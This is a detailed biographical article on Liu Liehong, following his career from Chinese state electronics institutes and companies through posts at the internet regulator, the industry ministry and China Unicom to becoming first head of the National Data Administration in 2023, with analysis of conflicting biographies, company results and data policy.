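# Liu Liehong: career from state electronics companies to head of China's National Data Administration

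## From research institutes to the top of two state electronics groups, to 2018

Liu Liehong has headed China's National Data Administration (NDA) since July 2023. The agency coordinates the sharing, development and use of the country's data. He also belongs to the Communist Party leadership group of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning ministry that manages the NDA, according to Xinhua's *China's data industry more than doubles in market size during 2021-2025 period* (2025). Before he entered government, he worked for more than 25 years in state research institutes and state electronics companies.

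Liu's English biographies do not give his exact date of birth, but two sources give his age. Ma (2023), in *Liu Liehong appointed head of national data bureau*, gave his age as 54 on 28 July 2023. The *Annual Report 2013* (2014) of Great Wall Technology, a listed computer maker that he chaired, gave it as 45 on 28 March 2014. If both are correct, he was born between late July 1968 and late March 1969.

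### How the state chooses company managers

Liu's two large employers were China Electronics Corporation (CEC), which makes computers, displays, chips and software, and China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), which makes military and civilian electronics. Both are central state-owned enterprises. The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) acts as the owner of such companies on the central government's behalf and can merge or close them. Mergers and closures cut the number of companies under SASAC from 196 in 2003 to 123 in 2009, according to Beijing Review's *SOE Watchdog Chiefs* (2010).

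SASAC also puts people in charge. A short notice from CECEP (2022), a central state company in environmental protection, shows the form: SASAC's Party committee made one man deputy Party secretary, director and general manager. A single decision filled a Party post, a board seat and an executive job. (English texts often call the general manager "president". It is the same job.)

The Party assigns people to ministries, provinces and state banks as well as to companies, and one person may work in all of them. Yang Xiaotang, president of CEC until 2005, had earlier run a petrochemical company and been mayor of Changzhou, deputy governor of Jiangsu province and vice-governor of the China Development Bank, according to China Electronics Corporation Holdings' *Annual Report 2005*. Officials also move from the Party's own offices into business. According to the *Annual Report 2022* of China Unicom,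 the telecom operator that Liu then chaired, one senior vice-president had come from the Party's Organization Department, its central personnel office. A transfer is weak evidence of how well somebody did in the previous job, because the notices are a line or two long and contain no reasons.

### Two institutes and a ministry research centre

Liu's earliest post in any of the biographies is deputy director of the No. 29 Research Institute under the Ministry of Electronics Industry. The China Development Research Foundation's *Liu Liehong* (2018), a delegate profile for a Beijing forum, and the World Economic Forum's *Liu Liehong* both list it. The company biographies from Great Wall Technology and China Unicom omit it.

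The ministry oversaw a network of numbered institutes. Federation of American Scientists' *China Electronics Corporation [CEC]* lists No. 14 in Nanjing with 5,500 employees, No. 54 in Shijiazhuang with 4,000 and No. 10 in Chengdu with 2,200, all within a system that developed radars, tracking stations and onboard electronics for spacecraft. The government abolished the ministry in 1998 and folded its work into a new Ministry of Information Industry. If the two profiles have the parent ministry right, Liu was deputy director of a defence-electronics institute before he turned 30, which would be a quick rise. But neither profile dates the job, so they may use the old ministry's name loosely.

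He then headed the No. 2 Research Institute, and here the four biographies name three different parent bodies.

| Biography | Written | Degree | Parent of the No. 2 institute | No. 29 institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Wall Technology | March 2014 | MBA, "Xi'an Transport University" | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | absent |
| World Economic Forum | 2015 or later, while Liu was at CEC | none | CETC | present |
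| China Development Research Foundation | for a forum in March 2018 | master's, Nanjing University of Science and Technology | CETC | present |
| China Unicom | 2023 | doctorate in management, no university named | Ministry of Information Industry | absent |

Most of the disagreement about the institute comes from reorganisation. Belt and Road Portal's *China Electronics Technology Group Corporation* (2016) describes CETC as the product of a merger of research institutes and high-tech enterprises within the former Ministry of Information Industry. CETC was officially founded on 1 March 2002, according to China Daily's *China Electronic Technology Group Corporation (CETC)* (2019). The institute therefore answered to the ministry before that date and to CETC after it, so both labels are correct if Liu was its head throughout the change. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT)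 is harder to reconcile with these dates, because it has existed only since 2008. Great Wall Technology probably used MIIT's name for the old ministry, which MIIT succeeded.

Only the Great Wall Technology biography lists his awards from Shanxi province in northern China: "Outstanding Young Scientist", "Outstanding Young Entrepreneurs" and an "Outstanding Personal Award". They suggest that he became known in Shanxi, most likely at the No. 2 institute, and that the work there was partly commercial.

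It is also unclear which degrees Liu holds. Zonebourse's *Lie Hong Liu*, an entry on a French financial-data site, lists an MBA from Xi'an Jiaotong University. "Transport" is a literal translation of *jiaotong*, so the first row of the table probably refers to the same university. He could hold an MBA from Xi'an, another master's from Nanjing and a doctorate. The doctorate may be recent, since it is missing from the biographies of 2014 and 2018, but such profiles can be out of date. The World Economic Forum's page has Liu's present title as its heading, while the text below says he "currently" runs CEC. The two forum profiles share whole phrases and the same list of memberships, so where they agree they should count as one source. None of the four biographies gives a year for any degree.

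After his time at the No. 2 institute, Liu became deputy general manager of CETC, the group that had absorbed the institutes. The dates of this job are also missing, but it cannot have begun before CETC was founded in 2002.

His next post was at CCID, the China Center for Information Industry Development, a research centre of the industry ministry. China Unicom listed two presidencies there, one of the research institute and one of CCID Information Industry Group Corporation, while the other biographies mention only one. CCID's commercial side includes CCID Consulting, whose *Annual Report 2023* called the company "the first listed consulting company in China". CCID sold research and advice on the electronics and information industry, which the ministry oversaw. Liu had come from one of that industry's largest state groups and left for another.

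### General manager of CEC

CEC dates from May 1989, according to China Daily's *China Electronics Corporation (CEC)* (2019), and grew out of the former Ministry of Electronics Industry. According to Belt and Road Portal's *China Electronics Corporation* (2016), it was the largest state-owned IT company in China and had 61 second-level subsidiaries, 13 of them listed holding companies. Liu was its general manager and a director. None of the biographies describes him as chairman of CEC or CETC.

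Liu's start date as president and chief executive is uncertain. The World Economic Forum profile is the only biography that gives a year, listing him in the post "since 2008". China Electronics Corporation Holdings' *Annual Report 2006* shows that an earlier president, Chen Zhaoxiong, also chaired several CEC subsidiaries, including Great Wall Technology. Webb-site's *China Electronics Huada Technology Company Limited* lists Chen as leaving the chair of another of those subsidiaries on 14 January 2008 and Xiong Qunli as taking over a week later. This change among CEC's leaders gives some indirect support for a new president arriving that year.

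Liu's own name is not on that list, however, and the first firm date for him at any CEC company is June 2010, when he joined the board of Great Wall Technology. If CEC's president also chaired Great Wall, as Chen had, Liu might have been expected to join sooner had he become president in 2008. But Great Wall's executive directors mostly joined and left in June, at two- or three-year intervals, so the delay does not rule out 2008. That date is plausible but rests on one profile. Liu was certainly at CEC by mid-2010 and its general manager by March 2014.

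### Great Wall Technology as an example

The job is best documented at Great Wall Technology, which had to publish accounts because it was listed in Hong Kong. SASAC had placed the company's parent, Great Wall Group, under CEC in a restructuring announced in August 2005. By 2013 CEC owned all of Great Wall Group, which held 62.11% of Great Wall Technology, and public investors held the rest. The company and its subsidiaries employed about 59,000 people and made personal computers, televisions, power supplies and magnetic heads for disk drives. One subsidiary, TPV, made more computer monitors than any other company in the world.

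Liu was chairman, executive director and legal representative, the person who acts for a Chinese company in law. He also sat on TPV's board as a non-executive director. Du Heping was chief executive, so Liu's role was more oversight for the controlling shareholder than daily management.

In 2013, Great Wall Technology lost RMB 550 million on turnover of RMB 92.8 billion, which was down 3.2%. Its results had worsened every year since Liu joined the board, with profit falling from RMB 1.74 billion in 2010 to RMB 748 million in 2011 and RMB 131 million in 2012. Gross profit was under 7% of sales, so the company had little room for error.

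In his chairman's statement, Liu put much of the blame on televisions. TPV had taken over the Dutch company Philips's television business through a joint venture, and that business was still losing money, though much less than before. He wrote that the company was "not optimistic" about the European market. He also reported that TPV had closed nine companies to shorten its chain of subsidiaries, and that a unit making solar inverters had limited the damage from the bankruptcy of an American customer, Satcon. In 2014, TPV planned to cut the television losses further and move its power-supply business towards more expensive products.

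The statement mentions only the loss before tax, RMB 105 million. Tax of RMB 445 million brought the total loss to RMB 550 million. Without a gain of RMB 547 million on the disposal of land-use rights, the loss before tax would have been about RMB 650 million. Outside investors in the subsidiaries, where Great Wall Technology often held only part of the shares, bore a loss of RMB 624 million, while the company's own shareholders were left with a profit of RMB 74 million.

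It is hard to say how much of this was Liu's doing. He was chairman throughout the year and signed the account of it. But the annual report does not connect him personally with the Philips deal, and the television losses arose in a company two levels down, with its own board and management.

The accounts also show dealings between Great Wall Technology, which Liu chaired, and its ultimate parent, CEC, where he was general manager. Great Wall Technology's subsidiaries kept money on deposit with CEC's in-house finance company. Deposits by one of them, Great Wall Kaifa, peaked at RMB 599.6 million, just under a cap of RMB 600 million. Hong Kong's listing rules treat such dealings as transactions with a connected party, and the larger ones needed the approval of the independent shareholders. On 16 December 2013, CEC and Great Wall Group offered to buy out Great Wall Technology's public investors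 and delist the company. The independent shareholders had to approve the delisting, and the offer was still open when Liu signed the annual report on 28 March 2014.

He may have held other such posts. The same biography lists him as a former president of China Electronics Industry Corporation and of CEC CoreCast, another company in the group, but neither appears in the later biographies.

### Return to CETC

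On 13 April 2017 SASAC changed the leadership of 14 state companies, and Liu returned to CETC, probably as both general manager and deputy Party secretary. China Daily's *On the move* (2017) named him only as the group's new deputy Party chief and explained that this post ranks below the general manager, which would make the move look like a demotion. But the China Development Research Foundation profile says he became president of CETC in 2017, and China Unicom's biography also lists him as CETC's general manager. The CECEP notice suggests an explanation, since a general manager can also be deputy Party secretary. The newspaper seems to have reported only one of two appointments. No biography gives the month he became general manager, but April is likely, and this fits with his departure from the TPV board on 22 May, according to Zonebourse.

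Unlike Great Wall Technology, CETC was one of the ten military industry groups under direct central control. It had 140,493 employees in 2016, according to the Belt and Road Portal. Its defence products included airborne early warning, radar and electronic warfare systems and equipment for drones, and it sold policing, e-government and traffic systems to civilian customers. China Daily put its main business revenue for 2017 at 204.18 billion yuan and its profit at 20.3 billion, close to 10% of revenue. Liu was there for a little over eight months of that year, so the result owes at least as much to what he inherited as to his own work. His biographies do not mention any project or decision of his at CETC.

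Alongside these jobs he sat on the 12th National Committee (2013–2018) of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), a national advisory body that cannot make law. He was also a vice-chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, the China Information Technology Industry Federation and the Chinese Institute of Electronics. The organisers of the forum in Beijing on 24–26 March 2018 still listed him among the business delegates, as president of CETC.

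## Regulator, then chairman of China Unicom, 2018 to 2023

Liu moved from CETC into government in July 2018. According to China Daily's *Telecom veteran appointed nation's data bureau chief* (2023), he was deputy head of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, from then until June 2020, vice-minister at MIIT until August 2021, and then chairman of China Unicom, a state telecom operator that MIIT regulates.

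### Deputy head of the internet regulator

The CAC regulates internet content, cybersecurity and personal data. The US-China Business Council's *Cyberspace Administration of China/ Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission* (2021) dates it to 2011, when the government set it up to manage the internet more tightly, and describes it as a censor as well as a regulator. Its staff and leaders also serve as the office of a Party commission on cyberspace, which Xi Jinping chairs, so Liu's China Unicom biography lists two vice-ministerial titles for these years, although he had one job.

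Liu joined the CAC during a change of leadership. The CAC's website listed him as deputy director from July 2018, according to China Media Project's *This Week in China's Media* (2018), and Zhuang Rongwen took over as director on 31 July. In the same week, prosecutors charged a former director, Lu Wei, with taking bribes. The State Council, China's cabinet, announced Liu's appointment only on 14 August, in a list published in Xinhua's *State Council appoints, removes officials* (2018). The Party had probably filled its own post before the cabinet added the government title.

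Much of the CAC's work was policing what people published. In the second quarter of 2018, just before Liu arrived, the CAC and its local offices summoned the operators of 446 websites and, together with the telecoms authorities, shut down 1,888 sites. Platforms closed about 720,000 accounts. Liu's public appearances were about personal data and cybersecurity, which suited his background in the electronics industry, so he probably oversaw some of the technical work. But it is not clear from the reports of his speeches how the deputy directors divided their duties.

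His best-documented work concerns smartphone apps that collected more personal information than they needed. In the summer of 2018, China Youth Daily complained that several departments shared responsibility for the app market and that no system dealt with apps directly, according to a summary by China Media Project. In January 2019 four of those departments (the CAC, MIIT, the police ministry and the market regulator) began a planned year-long joint campaign, focusing on shopping, navigation, delivery and ticketing apps. Apps were not supposed to ask for information irrelevant to their service, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on apps illegally harvesting personal info* (2019).

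*Personal data protection a focus of Cybersecurity Week this year* (Cao, 2019) reports that by the time of Liu's press conference on 28 August 2019, the CAC had received about 8,000 reports of suspect apps and had ordered more than 100 operators to correct serious problems. Liu said his office had publicly named some companies to make users more careful, and he promised regulations on personal data and data security "as soon as possible".

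The campaign continued after Liu left, and by September 2020, three months later, regulators had ordered corrections to more than 1,000 apps, according to China Daily. The earlier figure counts operators rather than apps, so the two do not show a rate of growth. The CAC did not publish its draft regulations on network data, which covered some of what he had described, until 14 November 2021, when he had already changed jobs twice.

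In October 2019 Liu spoke at China's annual World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. At a session on data security he described data as an important national resource that could drive economic and social development (Zou, 2019, *Experts call for stronger global data security*). He said that people were paying more attention to how companies collected and managed data, especially children's, and he asked governments to cooperate on law and risk management. He was therefore already describing data as something to develop while working for the body that regulates it. In a more ceremonial closing speech two days later, he quoted a letter from Xi and said the guests included more than 20 foreign representatives of ministerial rank (Cheng and Liu, 2019, *Development of internet a shared global responsibility*).

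These reports do not link him to cybersecurity review, the CAC's power to examine technology bought for important networks. He may have worked on it, but the evidence from his two years at the CAC is limited to a press conference and a few speeches.

### Vice-minister for industry

Liu's move to MIIT was part of a batch of appointments that also included new general managers for a state machinery company and a state aerospace company, according to the Centre for China Analysis and Strategy's *China-Leadership*.

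MIIT regulates manufacturing, telecoms and the electronics industry, and much of its work is to make them grow. It wants companies to build more networks and sell more equipment, while the CAC is mainly concerned with controlling networks and data.

The two overlap, because MIIT also has to protect the networks that it promotes. Under rules on critical infrastructure, it supervises the security of the main telecom networks, and anybody who wants to probe them for weaknesses must report to it first, according to China Electronics News' *工信部进一步加强电信行业关键信息基础设施安全监督管理* (2021). But the ministry also treats security as an industry to develop. In July 2021, while Liu was vice-minister, it published the *Open Solicitation of Opinions on the Three-Year Action Plan* (2021), a draft plan for the growth of China's cybersecurity industry. The draft listed technologies that companies should pursue, and the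 public had four days to comment on it.

MIIT and the CAC each wrote their own data security rules. The lawyers Duan and Cai (2022) compared the two drafts in *循序渐进*. The MIIT draft set out how industrial and telecom companies should sort their data by importance and protect the important data. The CAC draft covered data on networks generally and added duties for online platforms and for companies that send data abroad. Duan and Cai found some overlap, but also that the two bodies were beginning to divide responsibility.

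*Timely Move* (Duan, Cai and Wang, 2021) dates the release of MIIT's draft to 30 September 2021, about a month after Liu left. Work on it had probably begun while he was there, but these accounts don't link him to it.

Other officials spoke for the ministry on apps. In October 2020 Wen Ku, a department director, announced that the ministry had inspected about 320,000 apps, told more than 1,100 companies to make changes and had 34 apps removed from stores, according to CGTN's *MIIT* (2020). Lu Chuncong, a deputy director in the ministry's communications administration, rebuked the large app companies at a meeting, the South China Morning Post reported. Three more officials answered the questions on apps, 5G and data security at a briefing in July 2021, according to China Electronics News' *工信部解读上半年工业和信息化热点* (2021).

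Liu's own subject in public was 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks. He gave progress reports every few months:

| Date of announcement | 5G base stations in China | Other claims |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | nearly 700,000 | over twice as many as the rest of the world combined |
| 23 February 2021 | over 718,000 | about 70% of the world's total |
| 19 April 2021 | 792,000 at the end of February | plan to build more than 600,000 in 2021 |
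| 26 May 2021 | 819,000 | over 70% of the world's total, and 310 million connected devices |

The first row needs a correction. The November 2020 figure of 700,000 5G base stations was probably a running total. IEEE ComSoc's *China says it has deployed 700,000 5G base stations this year* (2020) reported it as one year's construction, against a target of 500,000. But China had licensed commercial 5G in June 2019, and three months after the November figure, Liu gave a total of only 718,000.

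The later figures suggest that building had slowed. If 718,000 was the total at the end of 2020, operators had added only about 101,000 stations by the May announcement, a sixth of the year's target. But the May figure may have been some weeks old, and operators may have planned most of the work for later in the year. According to the April announcement from China's State Council (2021), the ministry would in any case shift its focus from coverage to speed and quality. Xinhua's *China leads the world in 5G base stations* (2021) reported the May figures without mentioning the target.

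At an industry congress in Shanghai in February 2021, Liu also addressed foreign governments and companies, calling for a "fair and healthy" business environment and more cooperation on 5G security (Ma, 2021, *Official calls for global 5G teamwork at telecom expo*). He asked partners to join a data security initiative that China had launched in 2020 and to agree on a common 5G security standard, so that countries would recognise each other's technology. Mobile World Live (2021) interpreted the initiative as a response to American efforts to keep out equipment from Huawei, the Chinese manufacturer. A shared security standard would also have been useful to MIIT because it would have helped Chinese suppliers sell abroad.

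### Chairman of China Unicom

Liu became chairman of the China Unicom group in August 2021. According to China Unicom's *Announcements & Notices*, his predecessor at the Hong Kong listed company, Wang Xiaochu, resigned on 27 August, and the board appointed Liu chairman and chief executive on 3 September. Chen Zhongyue served under him as president. Liu had not held both top posts at Great Wall Technology, where he was chairman and someone else was chief executive.

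As vice-minister, Liu had reported on the national 5G building programme, and he now ran one of the companies that had to pay for it. By mid-2021 China Unicom and China Telecom, which share their 5G networks, had more than 460,000 5G base stations in service, according to China Unicom's *Interim Report 2021* (2021). That was over half of the national total that Liu had announced in May.

The state held control through the parent group, which had an effective 52.1% of the Hong Kong company at the end of 2021. Public investors in Hong Kong held 20.1%, and outside shareholders of an intermediate company listed in mainland China held the other 27.8%. The intermediate company's strategic investors included the internet companies Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and JD.com.

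China Unicom had lost its New York listing before Liu arrived. On 31 December 2020 the New York Stock Exchange announced that it would delist the company under an order from the US president. The exchange withdrew the plan on 4 January 2021 and revived it two days later, and the delisting took effect on 18 May. The only step left for Liu's first weeks was ending the programme through which Americans had held the shares, which the company had scheduled for 18 October.

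A second American restriction came in January 2022, while Liu was chairman, when the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, revoked the right of China Unicom's American unit to provide telecom services in the United States. The company left this out of its list of major events for 2022. Its total revenue grew by 8.3% that year, so any revenue it lost in America was small compared with its business in China.

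In October 2022 Liu became an alternate member of the Party's 20th Central Committee, which leads the Party between congresses. Alternates attend its meetings but do not vote. A Central Committee normally sits for five years, so his term should run until 2027, but alternates can lose their seats early or become full members. China Unicom still listed him as an alternate in spring 2023, but that does not show whether he was still one in late 2026.

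### Five businesses

In December 2021, three months after Liu took over, the company announced a new strategy. China Unicom's *Annual Report 2021* sets out five main businesses, each with "Big" in front of its name:

- **Connectivity** is the traditional business of mobile phones and broadband, plus connections for machines. In 2022 the company had about 386 million connected devices, more than it had human customers.
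- **Computing** means data centres and a cloud service, Unicom Cloud, which rents out computing power and storage.
- **Data** covers the storage, organisation and analysis of data for customers.
- **Applications** are finished products for particular industries, such as 5G networks for factories and mines.
- **Security** protects customers' networks and data.

The slogan for the data business was "factorisation of data and digitisation of factors". It refers to the Chinese policy idea that data is a factor of production, an input like land, labour and capital that people can price and trade.

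Governments were important customers for data services. In its report for 2022, China Unicom said it had in recent years helped more than 20 provincial and 100 municipal governments to digitise their work, and had supported 25 ministries and commissions with data technology. It sold government offices a data platform called Zizhi, along with services for organising, securing and visualising records. The descriptions suggest that governments paid mostly for tools and skilled work, and less for data that China Unicom owned. The company did not publish how much of the revenue came from governments, and "in recent years" includes work from before Liu's arrival.

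### The results for 2022

Liu led China Unicom for only one full calendar year, 2022. Revenue rose 8.3% that year to RMB 354.9 billion, and profit for the company's shareholders rose 16.5% to RMB 16.7 billion. Cloud revenue grew 121% to RMB 36.1 billion, and data revenue grew 58% to RMB 4.0 billion.

The data business still brought in only about 1.3% of service revenue, which was RMB 319.3 billion and excludes sales of phones and other equipment. Cloud brought in about 11%. The older mobile and broadband business still supplied 78%, but it grew by only 3.1%.

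About two-thirds of the increase in service revenue, RMB 15.7 billion, came from what the company calls "Industry Internet", digital services for organisations. General, administrative and other operating costs rose by RMB 13.5 billion, which the company attributed mainly to the cost of providing these services. If that is right, much of the added revenue went on providing them.

The cloud figure also calls for caution. Cloud revenue rose by RMB 19.8 billion, more than revenue from the whole Industry Internet business did. If all cloud revenue counts as Industry Internet revenue, as the report's layout implies, revenue from the rest of that business must have fallen by about RMB 4 billion, even though data services and machine connections both grew quickly. The company defines cloud revenue broadly, including integration, interconnection and security work. Some contracts probably moved into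 the cloud category, in which case underlying growth was well below 121%.

In his chairman's statement of 8 March 2023, Liu also pointed to a rise of more than 90% in the share price. He measured it from an intraday low in October 2022 to an intraday high in March 2023, the most flattering way to measure it. He named AI-generated content among the technologies that would place heavier demands on networks and computing. He planned to raise investment in computing by over 20% in 2023, to roughly RMB 15 billion.

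### How much of this was Liu's doing

Industry Internet revenue is the best test, because the company published comparable figures for several years before he came.

| Year | Industry Internet revenue (RMB billion) | Growth | Liu in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 23.0 | | no |
| 2019 | 32.9 | 43% | no |
| 2020 | 42.7 | 30% | no |
| 2021 | 54.8 | 28% | from September |
| 2022 | 70.5 | 29% | all year |

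The business grew at nearly the same rate in the year before Liu came, the year he arrived and his one full year there. Growth picked up during 2021, from 23.6% in the first half to about 34% in the second, but Liu was there for only the last four months and announced his strategy in December. Sustaining 29% growth is still an achievement, since it takes more new sales each year as the business gets larger.

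The company's overall results were also improving already. Profit grew by about 10% in 2020, 15% in 2021 and 16.5% in 2022. Liu called the 8.3% rise in revenue the highest for nine years, which is true of full years, but in Wang's last half-year revenue had grown by 9.2%. (That half-year had an easy comparison, with the first months of the pandemic.)

The five businesses also predated Liu. Wang's strategy had combined 5G with AI, blockchain, cloud computing, big data and edge computing. The company had founded a digital services subsidiary, Unicom Digital Technology, in February 2021. Chen, the company's president, had joined that same month.

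Liu's own influence was most likely in security, given his time at the CAC. By the end of 2022 the company had a dedicated security department, a research institute and more than 1,200 security staff, and it reported that security revenue had risen by 380%. It did not give the amount, so the rise may have been from a very small base, and it did not credit the idea to anyone in the report. On the evidence as a whole, Liu reorganised and renamed a business that was already growing quickly, and kept it growing.

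Liu left China Unicom in July 2023, but sources differ on the date. Caixin's *China Appoints Telecom Boss to Head Newly Created Data Regulator* (2023) reported that he stepped down on 14 July. The listed company's notice, China Unicom's *Resignation of Chairman and Chief Executive Officer*, dates his resignation to 30 July and attributes it to a "change in work arrangement". Both dates can be right if he gave up the group post first and the listed company's posts later, the order in which he had taken them up. The group went more than four months without a new chairman, until Chen's appointment, which China Unicom's *Appointment of Chairman of Ultimate Parent Company, Unicom Group* (2023) announced on 25 November.

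## Appointment as first head of the National Data Administration, 2023

Liu left China Unicom in July 2023, shortly before he became the first head of the National Data Administration. The government had proposed the agency in March, as part of a reorganisation of Party and state bodies, and opened it in October. Its main purpose was to carry out an older policy of treating data as a factor of production.

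### Data as a factor of production

China made data a factor of production in stages. The five-year plan of 2016 called data a "basic strategic resource", and the Party's Central Committee listed it among the factors of production in 2019, according to *The People's Republic of Data* (2026), a staff paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. In April 2020 the Central Committee and the State Council made it the fifth factor, after land, labour, capital and technology. In December 2022 they issued a fuller policy, translated in CSET's *Opinions of the CCP Central Committee and the State Council* (2022). Its 20 measures cover property rights, trading, security and the division of revenue, according to Fan's *New data governance regulator unveiled* (2023).

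DigiChina's *China Wants to Put Data to Work as an Economic Resource* (2022) explains the economic argument. Many companies could use the same records at once without using them up, but whoever holds the records can shut the others out. Holders have little reason to help their competitors, so they keep useful data to themselves. State-backed exchanges are meant to help buyers and sellers find each other. DigiChina doubted that this would be enough, because the largest internet companies don't want a price on their data. A price would help antitrust officials measure their market power.

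Hospital records show how hard the idea is to apply. In spring 2026 a hospital in Shandong province sold more than 1,000 records of patients with liver failure to a local company for 30,000 yuan ($4,399), or less than 30 yuan a record, according to Caixin's *Chinese Hospitals Are Selling Patient Data to Fuel the AI Boom* (2026). The company was training an AI model to diagnose liver disease, and the free data it had tried lacked unusual cases, so the model raised too many false alarms. The records were useful to the company, but there was no obvious way to price them. Hospitals spend heavily on cleaning and labelling old files, while the raw files sell for very little. China's accounting rules value data starting from the cost of producing it, which may be very different from what a buyer would gain.

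Privacy law adds a second difficulty. Caixin's *China's Hospitals Are Turning Patient Data Into a Cash Cow* (2026) describes two ways to protect patients. If a hospital removes everything that could identify a person, the records no longer count as personal information. But drug trials often need to trace a record back to its patient, so the hospital replaces the name with a code and keeps the key. These records are worth more, but they remain personal information and require the patient's consent, which is awkward to obtain from people treated years ago.

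### The plan of March 2023

Premier Li Keqiang signed the reorganisation plan on 5 March 2023. The government submitted it to the National People's Congress, the legislature, on 7 March, according to China's State Council, and the congress approved it on 10 March. According to NPC Observer (2023), a website about the legislature, the NDA is legally a "national administration" under a ministry or commission, a semi-independent body that does its own administrative work while its parent, here the NDRC, oversees it.

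The plan moved duties from the CAC and the NDRC to the NDA. The first eight rows of the table follow DigiChina's *Translation* (2023). The last four, on security and enforcement, follow The China Project's *China's new National Data Bureau*.

| Task | Before the reorganisation | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning "Digital China", the national digitisation programme | CAC | NDA |
| Digitising public services | CAC | NDA |
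| Smart cities | CAC | NDA |
| Sharing data between industries and government departments | CAC | NDA |
| Planning the digital economy | NDRC | NDA |
| National big data strategy | NDRC | NDA |
| Basic rules for data as a factor of production | NDRC | NDA |
| Planning digital infrastructure | NDRC | NDA |
| Cybersecurity review | CAC | CAC |
| Control of data sent abroad | CAC | CAC |
| Classifying data within each industry | industry regulators | industry regulators |
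| Enforcing the laws on data security and personal information | several bodies | several bodies |

According to the official explanation of the plan, the country must strengthen the management, development and use of data. The China Project interpreted the reform as an attempt to separate the economic side of data policy from the security side, and to check the CAC, which had expanded from censorship and cybersecurity into subjects such as rural digitisation. Xu (2023), in *What does China's newly launched National Data Bureau mean to China*, thought the CAC had too much to do. There was also a practical case for a coordinator, because about 15 government bodies dealt with data and 18 provinces and cities had already set up their own data bureaus.

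### Who regulates data security

The CAC kept its main powers over security and personal data under the plan, and the official explanation made "overall stability" in existing data security arrangements a condition of the reform. The plan therefore does not support several press accounts that describe the NDA as a data security regulator.

On 6 March 2023, the Wall Street Journal reported that a new agency would decide whether multinational companies could export data from China and would look for weaknesses open to cyberattack, according to Tanna's summary for Reuters. The plan submitted the next day included neither power. Hengesbaugh (2023), in *China Proposes Significant Reorganization of Data Protection Regulatory Structure*, still expected the agency to control data exports and the rules on collecting personal information. In Inside Privacy's *China Reveals Plan to Establish a National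 Data Bureau* (2023), lawyers at another firm read the plan more accurately. They told companies that security and personal information would probably stay outside the agency's remit, so companies would have one more regulator to deal with.

Chinese and Hong Kong newspapers repeated the error for months. In July the South China Morning Post's *China Unicom boss Liu Liehong tipped to be named head* described a bureau "overseeing data security and digitalisation". On the day the agency opened, an academic quoted in Global Times' *China inaugurates National Data Bureau to safeguard data security, boost digital economy* (2023) called data security one of its major tasks. China Daily's *National Data Administration key to data security and development* (2023) credited it with the power to "enact laws on data security", although only the National People's Congress and its standing committee can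 pass laws in China.

The confusion is understandable, because Liu himself included "strengthening data security governance" in a list of the agency's tasks on 23 November 2023. The speech, translated in Geopolitechs' *The first elaboration on China's policy for promoting "data infrastructure"*, shows that he had in mind encryption, digital identity and privacy computing (techniques for analysing data without revealing it). The NDA could promote these as part of the systems through which companies exchange data, which is very different from investigating a company or blocking an export.

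Xu was less sure that the division would last. He wrote that the boundary between the two agencies was "not clearly drawn" and expected the NDA to take over some of the CAC's security work. The NDA had not taken over security assessments of data leaving the country by August 2026, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission still described the CAC as running them.

### Rank

The translated plan does not give the NDA's rank. Inside Privacy described it as a deputy-ministry-level body. In July, Zhu, Huang and Xu reported the same for Reuters, citing three unnamed sources who saw the rank as a sign of political importance. Lingua Sinica's *National Data Administration of China* also lists it as vice-ministerial, with five departments.

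The NDA's vice-ministerial rank put it level with the National Anti-monopoly Bureau, which the government had upgraded in 2021 during its campaign against the large internet companies. But the NDA ranks below the full ministries it has to persuade to share their data. The China Project expected resistance and thought the agency might need political backing to overcome it, perhaps through the NDRC's influence in a new Party commission on technology. Liu had already held vice-ministerial posts at the CAC and MIIT.

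### The appointment

The press reported Liu's appointment before the government announced it. Sources told the South China Morning Post that the decision had been made the previous week and that staffing was being arranged. Zhu and colleagues had four sources for the appointment, and China Unicom's listed company told them that any role for Liu at the bureau was "subject to the decision of the PRC government". *The National Data Administration just got its inaugural director* (2023), a 29 July note by the consultancy Trivium China, places the rumours in the previous week, so these reports probably appeared in the week of 17 July. If so, the decision was made around 14 July, the earlier of the two dates given for Liu's departure from China Unicom.

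The State Council announced the appointment on 28 July. Xinhua's report of the notice covers Liu in half a sentence, within a list of appointments and removals that also includes a new deputy director for the CAC. It gives no reasons, so everything written about why the government chose him is interpretation.

Most of that interpretation concerned his experience, which China Daily put at more than three decades in electronics and information technology. Pan Helin of Zhejiang University told the newspaper that Liu's posts in government and the communications industry would help him standardise data trading and carry out the big data strategy. Wang Yong, an economist at Tsinghua University, expected Liu's background to help traditional industries go digital. Both men were commenting in a state newspaper on an appointment already made, and neither mentioned a weakness or suggested another candidate.

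Trivium China found it hard to imagine a better qualified candidate. It said Liu had worked on both sides of data policy, security at the CAC and mostly development at MIIT, and credited him with expanding China Unicom's data business.

The first point is better supported than the second, because China Unicom's digital services had been growing at nearly the same rate before he arrived. His experience of security may have been broader than Trivium China suggested. SESEC (2023), a European standards office in China, reported that at MIIT he supervised the departments for communications development, communications management and network security. If this is correct, he was responsible for some security work in both ministries, and some of the officials who announced MIIT's inspections of apps in those years reported to him.

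In the Reuters article, Zhu and colleagues wrote that Liu started as an engineer at a state research institute in 1990 and joined CETC in 2004, a date missing from his official biographies. They added that he became CETC's president five years later, but they probably confused CETC with CEC, since he became CETC's president only in 2017. If so, the article puts the start of his CEC presidency in 2009, a year later than the World Economic Forum's date.

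### Opening and first speech

The agency opened three months after the appointment, which Caixin had taken as a sign that it was ready to start work. Xi had asked for all the bodies created by the reorganisation to be in place by the end of 2023, so the agency was on schedule. According to Zhu and colleagues, some of its staff were to come from the NDRC department in charge of big data and others from the CAC.

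Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang attended the opening in Beijing on 25 October. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier calls for improved data utilization* (2023) reported that he asked for better sharing and use of data and for a balance between development and security. Xinhua's *China inaugurates national data administration, its significance explained* (2023) said that China was the first country to list data as a factor of production, which left the NDA with much unexplored work. Zhang Li, the head of CCID, where Liu had once been president, said this work included setting rules for property rights in data, trading data, and letting companies operate public data.

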